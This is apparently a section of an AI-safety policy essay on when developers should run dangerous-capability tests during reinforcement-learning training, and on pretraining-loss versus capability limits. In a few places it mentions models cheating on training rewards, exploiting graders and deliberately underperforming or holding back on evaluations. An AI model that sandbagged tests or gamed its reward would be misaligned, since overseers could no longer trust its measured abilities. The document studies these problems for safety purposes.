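At the slower pace, the developer should have started building the protections well before a model scored 0.50. At the faster pace, a model that can barely do the task would set off the alert. No test can give useful warning in that case, so the developer has to build the protections in advance or be prepared to pause. The calculation also assumes that the test allows a large inference budget. If more tokens would raise the score, the calculation needs an extra margin.

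### Changes that should trigger a test

In the example, one change to the recipe has the same effect as 1.5 to 2.25 doublings of compute. Changes to the reward or environment can have similar effects. In an earlier example, doubling the number of tasks raised the ceiling by more than nine points, and repairing a reward can restart progress that cheating had stalled. A developer should therefore test after any such change, even if its RL compute has barely grown. It should also test after switching to a new base model, raising the limit on answer length, or restarting training after a collapse.

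The developer knows about these changes first. After Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the previous trend, Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances and gave outside reviewers more detail than it gave the public, according to a passage quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. An internal rule that tied tests to recipe changes could have used this information, unlike a scheme that relied on release dates or published compute.

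To estimate the effect of a change to the training recipe, a developer can briefly train two copies of the same saved model, one with the old recipe and one with the new, and compare their scores on the dangerous-capability test. This comparison will miss gains that appear only with longer training, such as those from the larger batch in the study by Khatri and colleagues. A gain in the short comparison is therefore a reason to test early, but a poor result doesn't justify waiting.

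When a developer adds a new class of training environment, it should review what it tests as well as when, because the existing tests may miss new kinds of failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company trained for long-running tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring limited access. No capability curve would have forecast these failures, because they were failures of behavior, but they came with a change in the kind of task the model was trained for.

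### Testing during the run

A developer can also test saved copies of the model (checkpoints) during RL. Since the gains depend on the logarithm of compute, the tests should be evenly spaced in doublings. Testing at every half-doubling from 1,500 to 100,000 GPU-hours takes about 13 tests. At 0.06 per doubling, the score should rise by about 0.03 between tests.

The test has to be fairly precise to detect a change that small. With 200 tasks and 10 attempts at each, the standard error from sampling is at most 0.011. A checkpoint trained to refuse harmful requests will score too low, so developers also need a version without that training.

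Some tests are too slow to run this often. In one example from the Frontier Model Forum, novices carry out a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without, and their success is compared. Recruiting and supervising the participants takes far longer than a large cluster may need for half a doubling of compute. It is more practical to run an automatic test at every checkpoint and reserve the slow test for models that set off an alert. After an alert, training has to stop, or at least the model has to stay out of use, until the slow test is finished.

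Each checkpoint also tests the forecast. The residual is the measured score minus the predicted score. Suppose the developer predicted 0.53 at 1.4 times the original compute and measured 0.54, then predicted 0.56 at twice the original compute and measured 0.585. The first residual, 0.01, is within the sampling error. The second, 0.025, is also positive and is more than twice the standard error.

At that point, the original forecast is that the model will reach the danger level at 1.6 times its current compute, so the next test, scheduled for 1.4 times, would be early enough. But the score has risen by 0.085 over the doubling, which leaves it only 0.015 below the danger level. If the developer refits the line to that rate, the model is forecast to cross after about 13% more compute, so the next test has to happen sooner than scheduled.

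Scores below the forecast deserve less weight. A model may fall short because the system cuts off its answers, because it has learned to cheat on the training reward, or because it is holding back on the test. A developer that postpones tests whenever a score is below the forecast will postpone some of them because of one of these problems.

### Trial fine-tuning and heavy sampling

Checkpoints show what the general training run has done so far. To find out what more training could do, a developer can give a copy of the model a short RL run on the dangerous task itself. OpenAI did something similar before releasing gpt-oss-120b, an open model that anyone could train further. The company simulated an attacker by fine-tuning the model on biological and cyber tasks with its own training system. Its safety advisory group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability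 in either area, the level at which OpenAI's framework calls for stronger safeguards.

OpenAI ran its experiment to learn what an attacker could achieve with the released model, but the same method can also produce a forecast. The developer sets aside some of the dangerous tasks, trains on the rest, and measures the score on the held-out tasks at several amounts of compute. This gives a direct estimate of b for the dangerous ability, which a mathematics curve cannot provide. Training on the task itself should also raise the score faster than general training, so a short trial can substitute for a longer general run.

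A failed trial is weaker evidence than a successful one. A model that almost never succeeds at the task may learn nothing from a short trial, yet learn quickly after a general training run has raised its initial success rate. The developer can reduce this problem by giving partial credit or by starting with easier tasks. The trial also uses the current training recipe, so it doesn't measure the effect of later improvements to it.

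Another practical obstacle is that a successful trial creates the dangerous model the scheme is meant to warn about, so the developer has to isolate the copy and guard it closely. Scoring can also be difficult. A program can check whether an attack worked in cyber tasks, but for biology the developer may have to rely on a rubric, with the weaknesses described earlier.

Heavy sampling takes less compute than the trial and should come first, because it shows whether the model succeeds often enough for the trial to work. This step has been missed in practice. In its 2024 review, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had not used best-of-N sampling, which counts the best of a model's N attempts, or had not prompted the model to reason in writing. It judged the risk of seriously underestimating its models to be low, and began to track such gaps.

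### Limits tied to pretraining loss

Some researchers want developers to agree on limits that would apply before RL begins. In September 2026 Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Two months later Pachocki proposed common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would not cross each limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

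Loss is appealing for early warning because a developer knows it as soon as pretraining ends, before spending anything on RL. Kaplan agrees that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss also reflects better algorithms, which a limit on compute does not. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who prefers loss to compute for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Cotra, also at METR, calls loss a natural metric for limits.

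Kaplan's main objection is that loss leaves out RL. A limit on pretraining alone would push developers to scale up RL instead, which Kaplan warns may be more dangerous (The Rupture Brief, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026). Such a limit would have treated GPT-4o and o1 the same. The shift to RL could also be risky because a flawed reward can teach a model to exploit its grader, which pretraining doesn't have.

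In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among open reasoning models with the same loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores did (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or a mixture of pretraining data. If this result carries over to the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov thinks it may not carry over, particularly because companies under a limit would put more effort into whatever it didn't cover.

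Halving the speed would still help. Suppose a danger level is seven index points away and the best score rises by 14 points a year. The score would reach that level in six months, a month before the protections from the earlier example are ready. At 52% of that speed it would take between 11 and 12 months, and at 75% it would take eight, so either slowdown would leave enough time to finish the protections.

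Kaplan also objects that each company measures loss on its own code, so the figures are not comparable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider this fairly easy to solve, because a third party could prepare one dataset for everyone. They worry more that a company could cheat by inflating its model's loss. Loss is an average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A model that gives the letter Z zero probability therefore has an infinite loss on any text that contains it, however capable it is otherwise. An auditor would notice that trick, but a company could also change its tokenizer or train on data that makes the loss slightly worse. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors inspect the training data and algorithms and train the model a little further to bring out any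 hidden ability.

Their other concern is overhang, meaning progress that builds up unused while a limit is in force. Researchers would keep finding better pretraining methods, and a company that was later allowed to use them, or that broke the agreement, could catch up quickly. At the pace of 2026, one year of stored progress would lower OpenAI's loss by more than it fell between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra. For an early-warning scheme, lifting a limit is therefore the largest kind of recipe change, and forecasts made under the limit would no longer apply. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to restrict algorithmic progress as well, but they support the proposal because an overhang does net harm only if the later rush outweighs the time gained.

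They also think current base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. If so, a limit on loss has come too late to prevent the development it is mainly meant to slow.

The alternative is to limit capability, measured after RL by a general index or by tests of dangerous tasks. This covers every source of progress, but the developer can measure a model only after training it, the result depends on the inference budget, and the model might deliberately underperform. When Mowshowitz wrote on November 30, Anthropic had expressed a preference for capability evaluations without naming a metric. Kaplan's reply four days later gave Anthropic's scores on its internal index and, according to The Rupture Brief, called for independent testers and for evaluators embedded in the companies. It also suggested that regulatory scrutiny might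 deter companies from gaming the measure. OpenAI's essays don't name an outside verifier.

The two kinds of limit work best in sequence. Before RL, a developer can use loss to identify a base model that is strong enough to need closer testing. The developer then has to use capability tests to track how RL changes the model's abilities.

### A rough forecast or a fixed interval

There is a reasonable case for leaving forecasts out of safety rules altogether. In 2024 Anthropic could not confidently predict its own buffer. Its *Risk Report* (2026) still lists, as one limitation of its misalignment assessment, that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. A forecast can also give false comfort. When a sigmoid and a straight line fit the same scores, a developer that is behind on its protections has a strong incentive to believe the sigmoid, which levels off. A fixed interval doesn't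 depend on which curve the developer chooses.

But a fixed interval also depends on a forecast, that a model won't gain more than the buffer before the next test. That assumption goes out of date without anyone noticing. Epoch AI estimates that the best index score began rising nearly twice as fast in 2024, so a six-month interval came to span almost twice as much progress. The change in pretraining was larger. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss began falling seven times as fast, so a company that wanted to test after the same improvement in loss as before would have to shorten a six-month interval to 26 days.

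Scheduling tests by a poor forecast can still work better than testing at fixed intervals. The model in the earlier example is at 0.50, and the danger level is 0.60. Suppose its compute doubles every month and each doubling adds 0.06. It reaches the danger level after 1.7 months, so a six-monthly test detects this 4.3 months late. A forecaster who expects 0.03 per doubling predicts that the model will reach that level after 3.3 months. A test on that date is only 1.7 months late, even though the forecast assumed half the true rate of progress.

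Forecasts can create false comfort when developers use them to delay tests, so a rule can forbid that use. The developer keeps a maximum interval between tests and a list of changes that always trigger one, and uses the forecast only to test sooner. An overestimate then leads to an unnecessary test, while an underestimate leaves the developer no worse off than with the maximum interval alone. Starting work on protections takes more resources than running a test, so a developer may reasonably want to confirm the alert with a checkpoint or a trial run before committing months of work, provided that the confirmation takes days.

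Developers should also decide how to choose the curve before they see the data. They can commit to fitting both the sigmoid and the straight line and acting on whichever predicts the earlier threshold crossing. Embedded evaluators like those Kaplan proposes could keep the dated forecast, see the checkpoint scores as they arrive, and order the next test themselves if the residuals grow.
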